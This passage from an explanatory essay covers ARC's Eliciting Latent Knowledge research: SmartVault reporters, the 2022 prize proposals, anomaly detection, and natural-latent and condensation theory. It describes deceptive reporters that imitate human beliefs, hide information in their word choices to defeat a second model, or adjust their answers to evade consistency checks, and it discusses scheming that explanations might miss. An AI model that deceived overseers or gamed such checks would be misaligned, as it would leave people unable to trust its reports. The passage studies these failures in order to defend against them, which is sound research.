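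### Penalising inconsistency across inputs

A human simulator's answers can look reasonable in any one scene but form a suspicious pattern across many scenes. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a thief will take the diamond unless the SmartVault intervenes. The vault's actions have a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

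Let X be a harmless-looking feature of the actions, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, which can corrupt the camera's data stored nearby. When X is present, the predictor, which represents this mechanism, gives tampering a 49% chance. People can see X but don't know what it does, so they still give tampering a 1% chance. As a result, the diamond looks safe in about 50% of the predictor's forecasts, but people would expect 2%.

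When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator infers that either the vault stopped the thief or something tampered with the camera. These are equally likely in the human model, and either alone is enough to explain the footage, so the human simulator divides the 50% almost equally between them and hardly ever reports both. The translator gives the predictor's own probabilities, and in this example the two events are independent.

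| With X present | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Vault stops the thief | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6% | 0.5% |

Christiano and colleagues also give 0.5% for both under the human simulator, but only among scenes that look safe. Over all scenes with X, the figure is 0.25%. Both figures are far below 6%, so stopping the thief and tampering are negatively correlated in the human simulator's answers, though nothing in the world causes this. Trainers could collect answers from many scenes with X and penalise the negative correlation. In practice the events might not be independent, because the vault may have the resources for only one of them. The human simulator's answers would still show a more negative correlation than the translator's whenever X makes the diamond look safe more often than people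 expect.

If trainers compare a reporter's answers across randomly chosen scenes, a reporter that makes up its answers has to keep an enormous number of possible stories consistent, so answering honestly may take the least work. The counterexample is a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that trainers would find suspicious, and adjusts its answers to cancel them, which could make it look even more consistent than the translator.

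To know which way to adjust, this reporter needs to detect where people's expectations about footage are wrong. Running the full predictor on several scenes with X would show this, but would take a lot of compute. Suppose instead that the human model has size $N$, the predictor has size $10^{12}N$, and an intermediate model of size $2N$ is enough to show the same mistakes. If running time is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take $2\times10^6N$ units of time, or two millionths of the time for a single run of the predictor. A translator that took just 0.1% of the predictor's time would take $10^9N$ units, 500 times as much as the million runs.

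The existence of such an intermediate model is an assumption, but a fairly mild one here. The model only has to represent that the diamond looks safe unusually often after X, which a tally of past footage could show, and not how memory corruption works. It is less clear that one small model could anticipate every check people might devise. The paper that presents this counterexample calls it "very far from watertight".

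If they had to use these methods on a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and distrust a plan if any reporter said there was tampering. A reporter that fails outside training will probably give the answer a person would have given, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if only a few reporters give it, and one honest reporter would be enough to reveal the tampering. This argument no longer works if trainers reward reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with each other.

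### The 2022 prizes

ARC then asked the public for ideas and received 197 proposals, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022). It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to handle all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC also published a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals.

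The idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state earned only honourable mentions. The translator's answers should vary more than the human simulator's, because they can differ between scenes with identical footage. But a reporter can also earn this reward with variation that has nothing to do with the diamond, by using the predictor's state as a random seed. If a person would see a 30% chance of tampering, the reporter scrambles the predictor's activations into a random-looking number and uses it to report tampering in about 30% of such scenes.

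Several winners tried to reward useful variation in the reporter's answers by training a second AI to use them for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. Trainers can prevent that by allowing only short answers and checking them against each other, but the reporter can still hide information in its answers about details the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon or whether anyone has tampered with the camera. This counterexample requires an efficient code that also passes the consistency checks, which the Alignment Research Center considered a substantial extra assumption.

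Another winner used the fact that a human simulator can change its answer abruptly. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up entirely between two camera frames. The last two attempts are nearly identical, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Trainers could penalise jumps like this if the predictor always represented similar worlds in similar ways. It might not, because a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences can reverse a fact by inserting the word "not".

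The proposal most directly relevant to the crossover was to train a sequence of reporters alongside gradually more complex predictors, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. The first predictor would be simple enough that translation carries the smallest penalty. In the invented Game of Life example, the translator might grow to 100,000 bits by adding 1,000 at a time. Each addition carries a much smaller penalty than switching to a 20,000-bit human simulator, so the penalty never favours switching, even though the finished translator is five times as long as the simulator. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes only small updates.

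This approach stops working if the predictor starts making predictions in an entirely new way. A predictor that models gliders might also begin to track individual cells, at first giving the new method very little weight in its forecasts. The predictions change smoothly, but the translator suddenly needs a whole dictionary for cells. If that dictionary takes more than 20,000 bits, adding a human simulator for the new part takes fewer. The likely result is a reporter that translates some of the predictor's model and imitates a person for the rest.

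How serious this is depends on how suddenly real models acquire new concepts, which ARC's method isn't designed to estimate. The counterexamples to the winning proposals require circumstances more unusual than just a large predictor, which is some progress but well short of a guarantee.

### Making the predictor use human concepts

Other proposals are meant to bring the two sets of concepts closer together, so that there is less to translate. In one, the predictor has a helper that reasons only in the human model, perhaps much faster and better than any person. Partway through its work, the predictor translates its state into human terms and passes it to the helper. The helper makes some inferences, the system translates the result back, and the predictor finishes the forecast.

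A predictor that described the scene by simulating a human would gain nothing from the helper, because it would have to do the helper's work first. An honest description lets the helper do work the predictor has not already done. Training for accurate forecasts might therefore favour honest translation, even without any labels for the difficult scenes.

However, the predictor may benefit more from using the helper for something other than forming an accurate picture of the room. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the predictor needs the result of an unrelated computation. It could describe a world in which a computer in the corner of the room is running that computation and everything depends on the output. The helper then works out the output, which improves the forecast, but its picture of the room is false.

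The method also makes predictions less accurate. Time spent on the helper's reasoning is unavailable for the predictor's own, which is presumably more efficient. In a stricter design, everything passes through questions and answers in human terms, so the forecast loses whatever those terms can't express. Trainers could vary the helper's share of the work during training and reduce it to zero afterwards, but the predictor might still have learned to think in ways that are easy to translate and less accurate. The loss is smallest when the predictor's concepts are close to ours, which is also when translation takes little work even without the method. If the mismatch is large, the method conflicts with ARC's requirement that an honest system predict about as well as an ordinary one.

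### Extending the human vocabulary

Researchers can also change people's model of the world. Christiano and colleagues considered a method called imitative generalisation, which searches for changes to that model and keeps those that let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. This might teach people things that ordinary science would find too slowly. Explaining why a protein folds as it does could take far more computing power than training a network to predict the fold.

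Ideally, the search would add knowledge about transistors and leave the concept of a diamond unchanged. In the worst case, the best model doesn't represent diamonds or thieves at all. People could use it to forecast footage but would no longer know how to get information about the diamond from it, so they would again have to choose a reporter.

A more modest option is to keep the human concepts and add words for the model's. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, argues for this. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues developed a method for language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, on examples that show the concept. The new words let them control such things as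 flattery, wrong answers and text length.

They also asked the models what the new words meant. To test a description, they put it into a model's prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the intended effect. Some descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that a person would see as unrelated but that change the model's behaviour in a similar way.

This adds very little description length, since a single embedding is a tiny addition to a model. So at least some concepts the model can use have short names. But people already had the concepts of flattery and text length, and the method needs examples of what the word should mean, which nobody can supply for a kind of tampering that people can't recognise.

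The machine-only synonyms also show a weakness in the test, since a description can have the right effect on a model and still mislead a person. One model's description of its word for incorrect answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". That leaves out confident, well-written falsehoods, which are complete, coherent and meaningful, and are the wrong answers that matter most in the SmartVault.

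### From choosing a reporter to explaining a model

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited by the idea of asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. If the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them, the translator's answers are consistent because they reflect that connection, whereas the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for stories that people would find consistent. A method that could tell these reasons apart might identify the translator, however little computation the simulator needed. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good account of what a "reason" was.

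ARC's later work concentrates on such explanations and largely leaves out reporters. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an outside visitor's account, describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. It reports that ARC had since organised its work around the "matching sampling principle".

*Competing with sampling* (2025), an ARC update, explains the principle through the problem of estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes is impractical when they are very rare. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three is $10^{-18}$, so simple sampling needs about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows how the model's structure produces the catastrophe can estimate each condition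 separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

The principle holds that for any network there is an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can, for the same computation. If $M(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$ and the algorithm may take as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, its squared error should be at most

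$$\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)],$$

which is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. And because an explanation could otherwise just state the answer, the algorithm has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions.

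This programme involves all three kinds of cost. The explanation may be about as long as the network, and the estimate should take no longer than sampling. A second algorithm, which tracks the network's training, should find the explanation in about the time training takes. That could double the cost of training, which *Competing with sampling* calls a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. The explanation may be as incomprehensible as the network, because only an algorithm will read it.

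This avoids translating the whole network into human concepts, but it still requires some translation. A detector has to decide which outputs count as catastrophic, and a model cleverer than the detector could fool it. *Competing with sampling* mostly sets that problem aside. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by Michael Winer, includes the similar problem of how to reward an AI for making the world good rather than for making its user think it is good. This is the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to.

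The part closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, as when a rigged camera makes the diamond look safe. Winer can't explain how it would work, doubts that anyone else at ARC can, and reports that work on it is mostly on hold.

For now, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a model's structure and then train the model to reduce that estimate. It has an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons (a simple kind of neural network) with random weights, and it has launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve on it. But random networks haven't been trained, so they lack the structure that makes trained models hard to explain. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it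 in an estimate.

Some entrants in the prize competition proposed penalising reporters that contained a recognisable model of a human. ARC replied that a reporter could contain a scrambled model that nobody could detect. Anything harmful in a finished network could be scrambled too, which is partly why ARC plans to watch the network during training and hopes to record each piece of structure as it forms.

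*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by David Matolcsi, argues that an explanation of limited size has to leave most things out but must reliably include any scheming, meaning that the model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Scheming may make no difference to the model's performance in training, so a method that explains only what matters for performance could miss it. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the group now had clearer and bolder answers to most of the critique's questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

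### How the odds have changed

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. His co-authors had different views. ARC hasn't announced a penalty that selects the translator for every possible predictor, or shown that no such penalty exists, though it has moved to a different problem, which arguably changed the picture.

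Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, making them work for models trained on real-world data, and getting accurate enough estimates from them. The earlier 50% estimate had no deadline and was about whether a solution exists at all, so the two aren't directly comparable.

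His separate estimates are more informative. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, as surprising patterns in mathematics and physics usually have. He puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training at less than 50%. His main doubt is therefore about how hard the explanation is to find, while the 2021 penalties mostly applied to a reporter's length and running time.

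He presents the programme as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, to which he gives a 20–30% chance. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that the group will find out within 6 to 12 months.

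## The case that capable models share our concepts

ARC's method has to allow for any predictor the breaker can imagine, however strange its concepts. If capable models tend to arrive at concepts close to ours, such predictors may never appear in practice, and translation could stay short however large the models get. Wentworth has defended versions of this hope since 2020. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* he grants that a neural network's ontology might in principle have no faithful mapping to a human one, but he doesn't expect this, partly because researchers can already recognise a fair amount of what goes on inside networks.

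### Three claims in one hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, in the usual short form that the critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* repeats, is that there are fairly low-dimensional summaries of the world that are useful for prediction and that a wide variety of minds should converge on. This combines a claim about the world, that a few numbers about one part of it contain nearly all the information that matters to distant parts, with a claim about minds, that people, animals and neural networks will find the same summaries. Wentworth adds that these summaries include the concepts in everyday human thought and language. Easy translation depends on that addition, because AI systems could otherwise share concepts with each other and still be hard for us to translate.

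Soares gives a good argument for the claim about the world. His example is predicting the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a long time. Someone who knew the starting state precisely enough and could simulate every collision would get the right answer. Anyone else, however clever, could predict only the standard spread of velocities for a gas with that average energy. Nothing useful lies between these two predictions, so a superintelligence that can't run the full simulation has to use energy, or something equivalent, just as a physics student does. The hope is that "tree" and "window" resemble energy in this respect, though less perfectly.

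In *Alignment By Default*, from August 2020, Wentworth gave about a 10% chance that AI would turn out aligned if deep learning continued as it was, with researchers using whatever worked. He initially gave about a 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and in late 2021 he raised this to at least 85%. He was less sure that "human values" are a natural abstraction in their own right. The 85% figure is more relevant for a reporter because it is the probability that the concepts are there to be read, but it doesn't measure how many bits or steps it takes to read one.

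Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also point to how children learn words. A baby can pick up a new word from a handful of examples, which is far too little information to choose among all the possible ways of grouping objects, so the baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. If a predictor has done the same narrowing, trainers might need only a few labels to find the right concept in it, rather than a billion flawless ones. This is weaker evidence about AI than about people, because a baby has much the same kind of brain as the adults who teach it. Wentworth and Lorell add that engineers can merge separately trained networks and that studies have measured similar representations in different models.

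### Mediation, redundancy and temperature

The main result of Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper concerns two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has a probability model of two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Both models assign them exactly the same probabilities, but the models' latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$, may be completely different. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. When the result is applied to a reporter, Alice is the human and Bob is the predictor.

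A latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls. Early rolls help predict later ones only through what they reveal about the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it. The paper assumes that both agents' latents mediate in this way, as we normally want when a model explains why two things are correlated.

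A latent $\Lambda$ is redundant if you can work it out from either part, $X_1$ or $X_2$, alone, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a picture of it.

A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Temperature is redundant because any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to measure it. It is a mediator because, once it is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help predict their motion in a distant one.

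The theorem holds because a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, and fix the value of $\Lambda$. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and two independent quantities that are always equal can't vary. So $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$, which means $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

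If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and because Bob's latent mediates, her concept is a function of his latent. This holds even if Bob's latent is not natural, is far more detailed than hers, or is full of things she has never thought of. If Bob's latent is also natural, the argument works in both directions and the two latents carry the same information.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because $X_1$ trivially mediates between itself and $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

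Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why minds might use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so a system that must compress what it knows about one part to predict another will tend to keep the natural latent. It also contains everything that is redundant across the parts, so a system that must work even if it loses any one input will tend to track it. These are intuitions about well-optimised systems, and the paper proves nothing about training.

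### Two thousand coin flips

Concepts outside textbooks meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem has to tolerate errors. Write $H(A\mid B)$ for the average uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains once $B$ is known, and $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$ for the dependence between the two parts that $\Lambda$ fails to explain. For two parts, the approximate version is

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2).$$

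In the paper's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and finds the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median as the first.

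The first term on the right is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The second is also zero because the first batch determines its own median. The third is the uncertainty about the first batch's median for someone who has seen only the second batch. Computed with a short program, it is 0.058 bits. A rough calculation agrees. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of a half. That has a probability of 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

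Wentworth and Lorell's general formula doubles the larger redundancy error, which gives $0+2\times0.058\approx0.12$ bits. Counting the two errors separately gives 0.058 bits. The true figure, which can be calculated directly in this simple example, is about 0.04 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias is therefore almost never in doubt about the median.

### From leftover uncertainty to cost

A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low uncertainty of this kind means that some function of one variable usually equals the other. It does, because by a standard inequality, the probability that the best guess of the second variable from the first is wrong is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. If 0.12 bits remain, the error rate is at most 6%. But the function that makes this guess can be very long to write down or very slow to compute.

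Suppose people divide temperature into 1,024 steps, and a predictor uses the same steps but numbers them in a random order. This satisfies the theorem. The predictor's latent mediates exactly as well as ours, and $H(\text{ours}\mid\text{theirs})$ is zero. But a translator that works directly from the numbers still needs a list of which number means which step. The list takes about 8,770 bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million steps. If the predictor encrypted the numbers instead, it would still satisfy the theorem, and the translator might be short but would take impractically long to run.

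However, the predictor also has to use its own numbers, so it must contain some way of getting from them to forecasts. This suggests a simple bound on the translator's cost, although Wentworth and Lorell don't give one. A predictor that has the latent $\Lambda^B$ can generate a sample of $X_1$ from it. The translator can run that part of the predictor and then apply $f_1$, the human way of reading the concept off $X_1$. Its description length $C$ and running time $T$ satisfy

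$$C(\text{translator}\mid\text{predictor})\le C(f_1)+k,$$

$$T(\text{translator})\le T(\text{generating }X_1)+T(f_1),$$

where $k$ is the short set of instructions that connects the two steps. In the gas example, the predictor turns its scrambled number into a simulated chunk of gas, and the translator takes the temperature of the chunk. The list of 1,024 numbers is no longer necessary.

The result is also accurate. If $\Lambda^B$ mediates, the sample has the same relation to $X_2$ as the real $X_1$ does, so a reading from the sample disagrees with $X_2$ as often as a reading from $X_1$ does. With Carol's coin, one would take the bias, simulate 1,000 new flips and find their median. This median differs from the second batch's median slightly less than 2% of the time, as often as the medians of the two real batches differ.

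The crossover argument works only if the translator keeps growing, but for a concept that meets these conditions the translator's length can't exceed $C(f_1)+k$, which doesn't depend on the predictor's ontology. That bound is probably much less than the length of a full human simulator, because recognising a temperature takes only a small part of what a person knows. The running-time bound is weaker, since generating $X_1$ may take longer in a larger predictor, but the predictor has to do something like that anyway. Finding the translator could also be easy, because people can teach $f_1$ from ordinary examples of $X_1$ without looking at the predictor's internal state.

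### When the parts are only what people see

Whether this helps with the SmartVault depends on what $X_1$ is. If $X_1$ is the camera footage, the procedure generates footage from the predictor's latent and then judges from it whether the diamond is there. In that case, the procedure is the human simulator, and the bound shows only that imitation is easy.

Tampering also breaks the redundancy condition. Let $X_1$ be the footage and $X_2$ the contents of the room. Normally either one is enough to tell whether the diamond is present. After a thief rigs the camera, the footage shows a diamond that isn't in the room. Rare tampering may barely raise the average error. If it happens in one run out of a thousand, the uncertainty about the diamond given the footage is at most about 0.011 bits, a fifth of the figure for Carol's coin, but a reporter that relies on the footage is wrong every time there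 is tampering.

Ideally, the parts would therefore include something in the room itself, in a form people can read, such as the view from a second camera that the thief never touched. Training on one camera doesn't require a predictor to produce that view. The predictor may represent the room in its own variables, but then $f_1$ has to recognise a diamond in those variables, which is the original translation problem. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on $X_1$ and $X_2$, but in Christiano and colleagues' version of the problem, the human and the AI share only the observations.

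Redundancy can still help if a concept has many observable effects. A diamond affects the light from every angle, the weight on its stand and the result of a scratch test. If the predictor can generate several of these, a reporter can use each one to judge whether the diamond is there and treat any disagreement as a warning. The thief then has to fake all of them consistently. But this is much like installing more sensors, and it leaves the same kind of gaps.

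### Agents that almost agree

Alice and Bob need to make the same predictions only about $X_1$ and $X_2$. A person and a superhuman forecaster can agree about chunks of gas and disagree about everything else, so the forecaster can still predict better than people do, which is what makes it useful. But exact agreement is unrealistic even for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and approximate agreement isn't enough.

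*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows this with a counterexample to the theorem its writers had hoped to prove. In the example, a channel carries a million random bits. If the channel works, the output $X_2$ is an exact copy of the input $X_1$, and the natural latent is the million-bit message. If it is broken, the output is independent of the input, and the natural latent is empty. Alice assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

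Alice and Bob differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so it would take about 50 bits of evidence to persuade one of the other's view. The message meets the conditions for a natural latent in Alice's model to within about a billionth of a bit, and the empty latent does equally well in Bob's. Yet the two latents differ by a million bits. With a longer message and a suitably smaller probability, the latents can be arbitrarily close to exact while the gap between them grows exponentially with the divergence.

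One reply is that 50 bits is a large disagreement, and that Alice's and Bob's models describe different worlds. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can justifiably change how researchers divide up their subject. Another reply is that a sensible agent would have a variable for whether the channel works and a separate model for each case, rather than mixing the two hypotheses into one latent. Alice and Bob would then agree about each case and disagree about only one bit, the state of the channel.

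The post also offers a partial repair, which is to build a latent by redrawing each part of the world at random, conditional on the other parts. In the example, Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what each value implies about the world. A similar bound holds in general, but it gets worse as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

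The example closely resembles the SmartVault, where the owner is nearly certain that the camera faithfully copies the room, while the predictor has inferred that someone has rigged it. A theorem that requires the two to agree about the camera doesn't apply to the case where the owner most needs a translation.

### A proof withdrawn and replaced

A looser version of the redundancy condition requires only that one part add nothing about the latent once the other is known. Suppose the latent is the temperature of a gas together with the result of an unrelated coin toss, and the parts are two chunks of the gas. We can't determine the toss from either chunk, so the latent fails the strict condition. But it meets the looser one, because once we know the first chunk, the second adds nothing about the temperature or the toss. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet the looser condition "stochastic"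 and those that meet the strict one "deterministic".

Here one can obviously drop the coin toss and keep the temperature. They conjectured more generally that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. This would make the theory easier to apply. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which announced a proof in August 2025, stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data, by searching for three variables that each mediate between the other two.

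The proof was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe finding a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours of working through it. The forum version of *Natural Latents* carries a correction that calls the problem open, but it no longer is. In August 2026 Lorell, in *Redux*, published a new proof, which he had spent about a month developing with language models and which the proof checker Lean accepts. For any two finite variables, and any stochastic latent $V$, there is a deterministic function $\Gamma$ of those variables such that

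$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X_1)+H(\Gamma\mid X_2)\le C\,\big[I(X_1;X_2\mid V)+I(V;X_1\mid X_2)+I(V;X_2\mid X_1)\big].$$

The constant $C$ was 1,771 in Lorell's proof. Contributors soon reduced it to 96, showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95, and extended the result to any number of variables.

The size of the constant $C$ matters in practice. If the errors on the right add up to 0.01 bits, $C=96$ guarantees only that the deterministic latent's error is at most 0.96 bits, which is almost as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question can hold. If the true constant is close to 2, as Lorell expects from numerical tests, the limit is about 0.02 bits. The proof is also too unwieldy to explain much, and it shows that a suitable concept exists without giving a practical way to find it. Lorell would still like a proof that constructs $\Gamma$. The September 2025 theorem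 doesn't depend on this result, because it starts from a latent that is already redundant in the strict sense.

### Concepts that aren't natural latents

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either variable alone and the variables are independent once its value is known. Take two yes-or-no measurements, each equally likely to be yes or no, that agree three times out of four. An empty latent leaves 0.19 bits of their dependence unexplained. Using the first measurement as the latent explains all the dependence, but 0.81 bits of that latent can't be recovered from the second measurement. No other function of the two measurements improves on both.

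A concept is often closer to being a natural latent when the parts are larger. One roll of a die tells you little about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, so a rough estimate of the bias is nearly a natural latent between two batches of 500. The best candidates for natural latents are therefore concepts with plenty of evidence in every part, such as temperature or the shape of a common object. Other ordinary concepts fit badly, such as the number of chairs in a group, because you can't tell from one chair how many there are.

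In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work up to then. One of their main complaints was that his results described what information an abstraction carries but not how a mind encodes it. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had started working on it. The complaint applies equally to the 2025 theorem, as the scrambled temperature scale shows, and it is the one that matters most for the cost of translation.

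The reviewers also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide it, and no reasonable mind would use variables that jumble together five distant patches of space. The reviewers weren't persuaded, because physicists reasonably describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and the centre of mass mixes all of them. I think this is a serious problem when the variables are a predictor's internal ones, which needn't correspond to patches of space.

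Soares's main objection was to the mathematics. An earlier theorem he discussed with Wentworth held only for infinitely many variables, and Soares pointed out that there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth later conceded that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this objection, since it works for as few as two variables, with an explicit error.

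The reviewers also worried that a largely empirical hypothesis had gone almost two years without a major experiment. In addition, the theory has little connection to learning theory, which studies how many examples and how much computation learning requires. A concept may be a natural latent and still be hard for gradient descent to find, either in the world or inside a predictor.

### Condensation

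Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is another account of when two minds will share concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The clerks aim to keep the pile they fetch as small as possible for every combination of questions.

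Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. Suppose the shared mathematics takes 100 pages and each subject needs another 200. The clerk then has to fetch this many pages:

| Arrangement | Fluid mechanics | Population dynamics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined notebook | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Two self-contained notebooks | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Two notebooks and a shared one | 300 | 300 | 500 |

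Only the last arrangement, which treats differential equations as a separate subject, is best in every column. Ordinary compression minimizes only the total, so it does not favor this arrangement over a single combined notebook.

In the mathematical version, each notebook is a latent variable, and its number of pages is the variable's entropy. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of all the latents tagged with any of those questions, each conditional on the more widely shared latents. This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every set of questions.

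*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) compares two models of 36 points drawn from four clusters, which form two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones gets a perfect score for the whole sequence but does badly on most smaller sets, because later points require all the earlier ones. A model with latents for the centres of the groups and clusters does well on most sets, but not perfectly, because one point gives only a fair estimate of its cluster's centre. In a perfect condensation, each observed variable must be enough on its own to recover every latent that contributes to it, which is very similar to the redundancy condition on natural latents.

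Eisenstat proved that if two models are perfect condensations of the same variables, each latent in one model, taken together with all the more widely shared latents above it, is a function of the corresponding group of latents in the other model, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, with one shared latent and nothing above it. Condensation covers a hierarchy of concepts, which is closer to what a person or a large predictor has.

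For the approximate case, Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes conditions under which the latents in two models pair off one to one. The latents in each model have to be well separated, meaning roughly that no two of them contribute to almost the same set of observations. Without separation, each latent in one model should still follow from a small set of latents in the other. In his example, one person summarises a random walk by its position at the halfway point, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another chooses slightly different times. Their variables don't match one to one, but each of one person's variables is nearly determined by a few of the other's. He expects similar trouble with a picture of a tree, where there is no sharp difference in scale between the trunk, the branches and the twigs. The theory still lacks a good range of realistic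 examples.

This bears more directly on cost than the theorem on natural latents does. If each human concept depends on only a few of the predictor's latents, the reporter has few variables to read to report each concept. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the same property by saying that small pieces of condensed knowledge are enough to answer typical questions. But nobody has shown that training for accurate prediction produces condensed knowledge. Demski suggests that researchers could try to condense a network's activations after training, or design networks that condense as they learn. Demski also notes that for some data, no condensation is even approximately perfect.

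The function that combines those few variables can still be long. It can also be slow to compute, because the theory counts only the work of fetching notebooks, not the work the clerks do to follow the instructions in them. A one-page notebook that takes a trillion steps to work through therefore counts the same as a one-page list of answers.

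## The case that cost does not decide the matter

The arguments so far depend on which reporter is shorter, faster or easier to find. But trainers can only reward answers that an evaluator accepts, whether or not the reporter translated to produce them. If the evaluator makes mistakes, a reporter that reproduces them may score higher than an honest one, no matter how short, fast or easy to find the honest one is.

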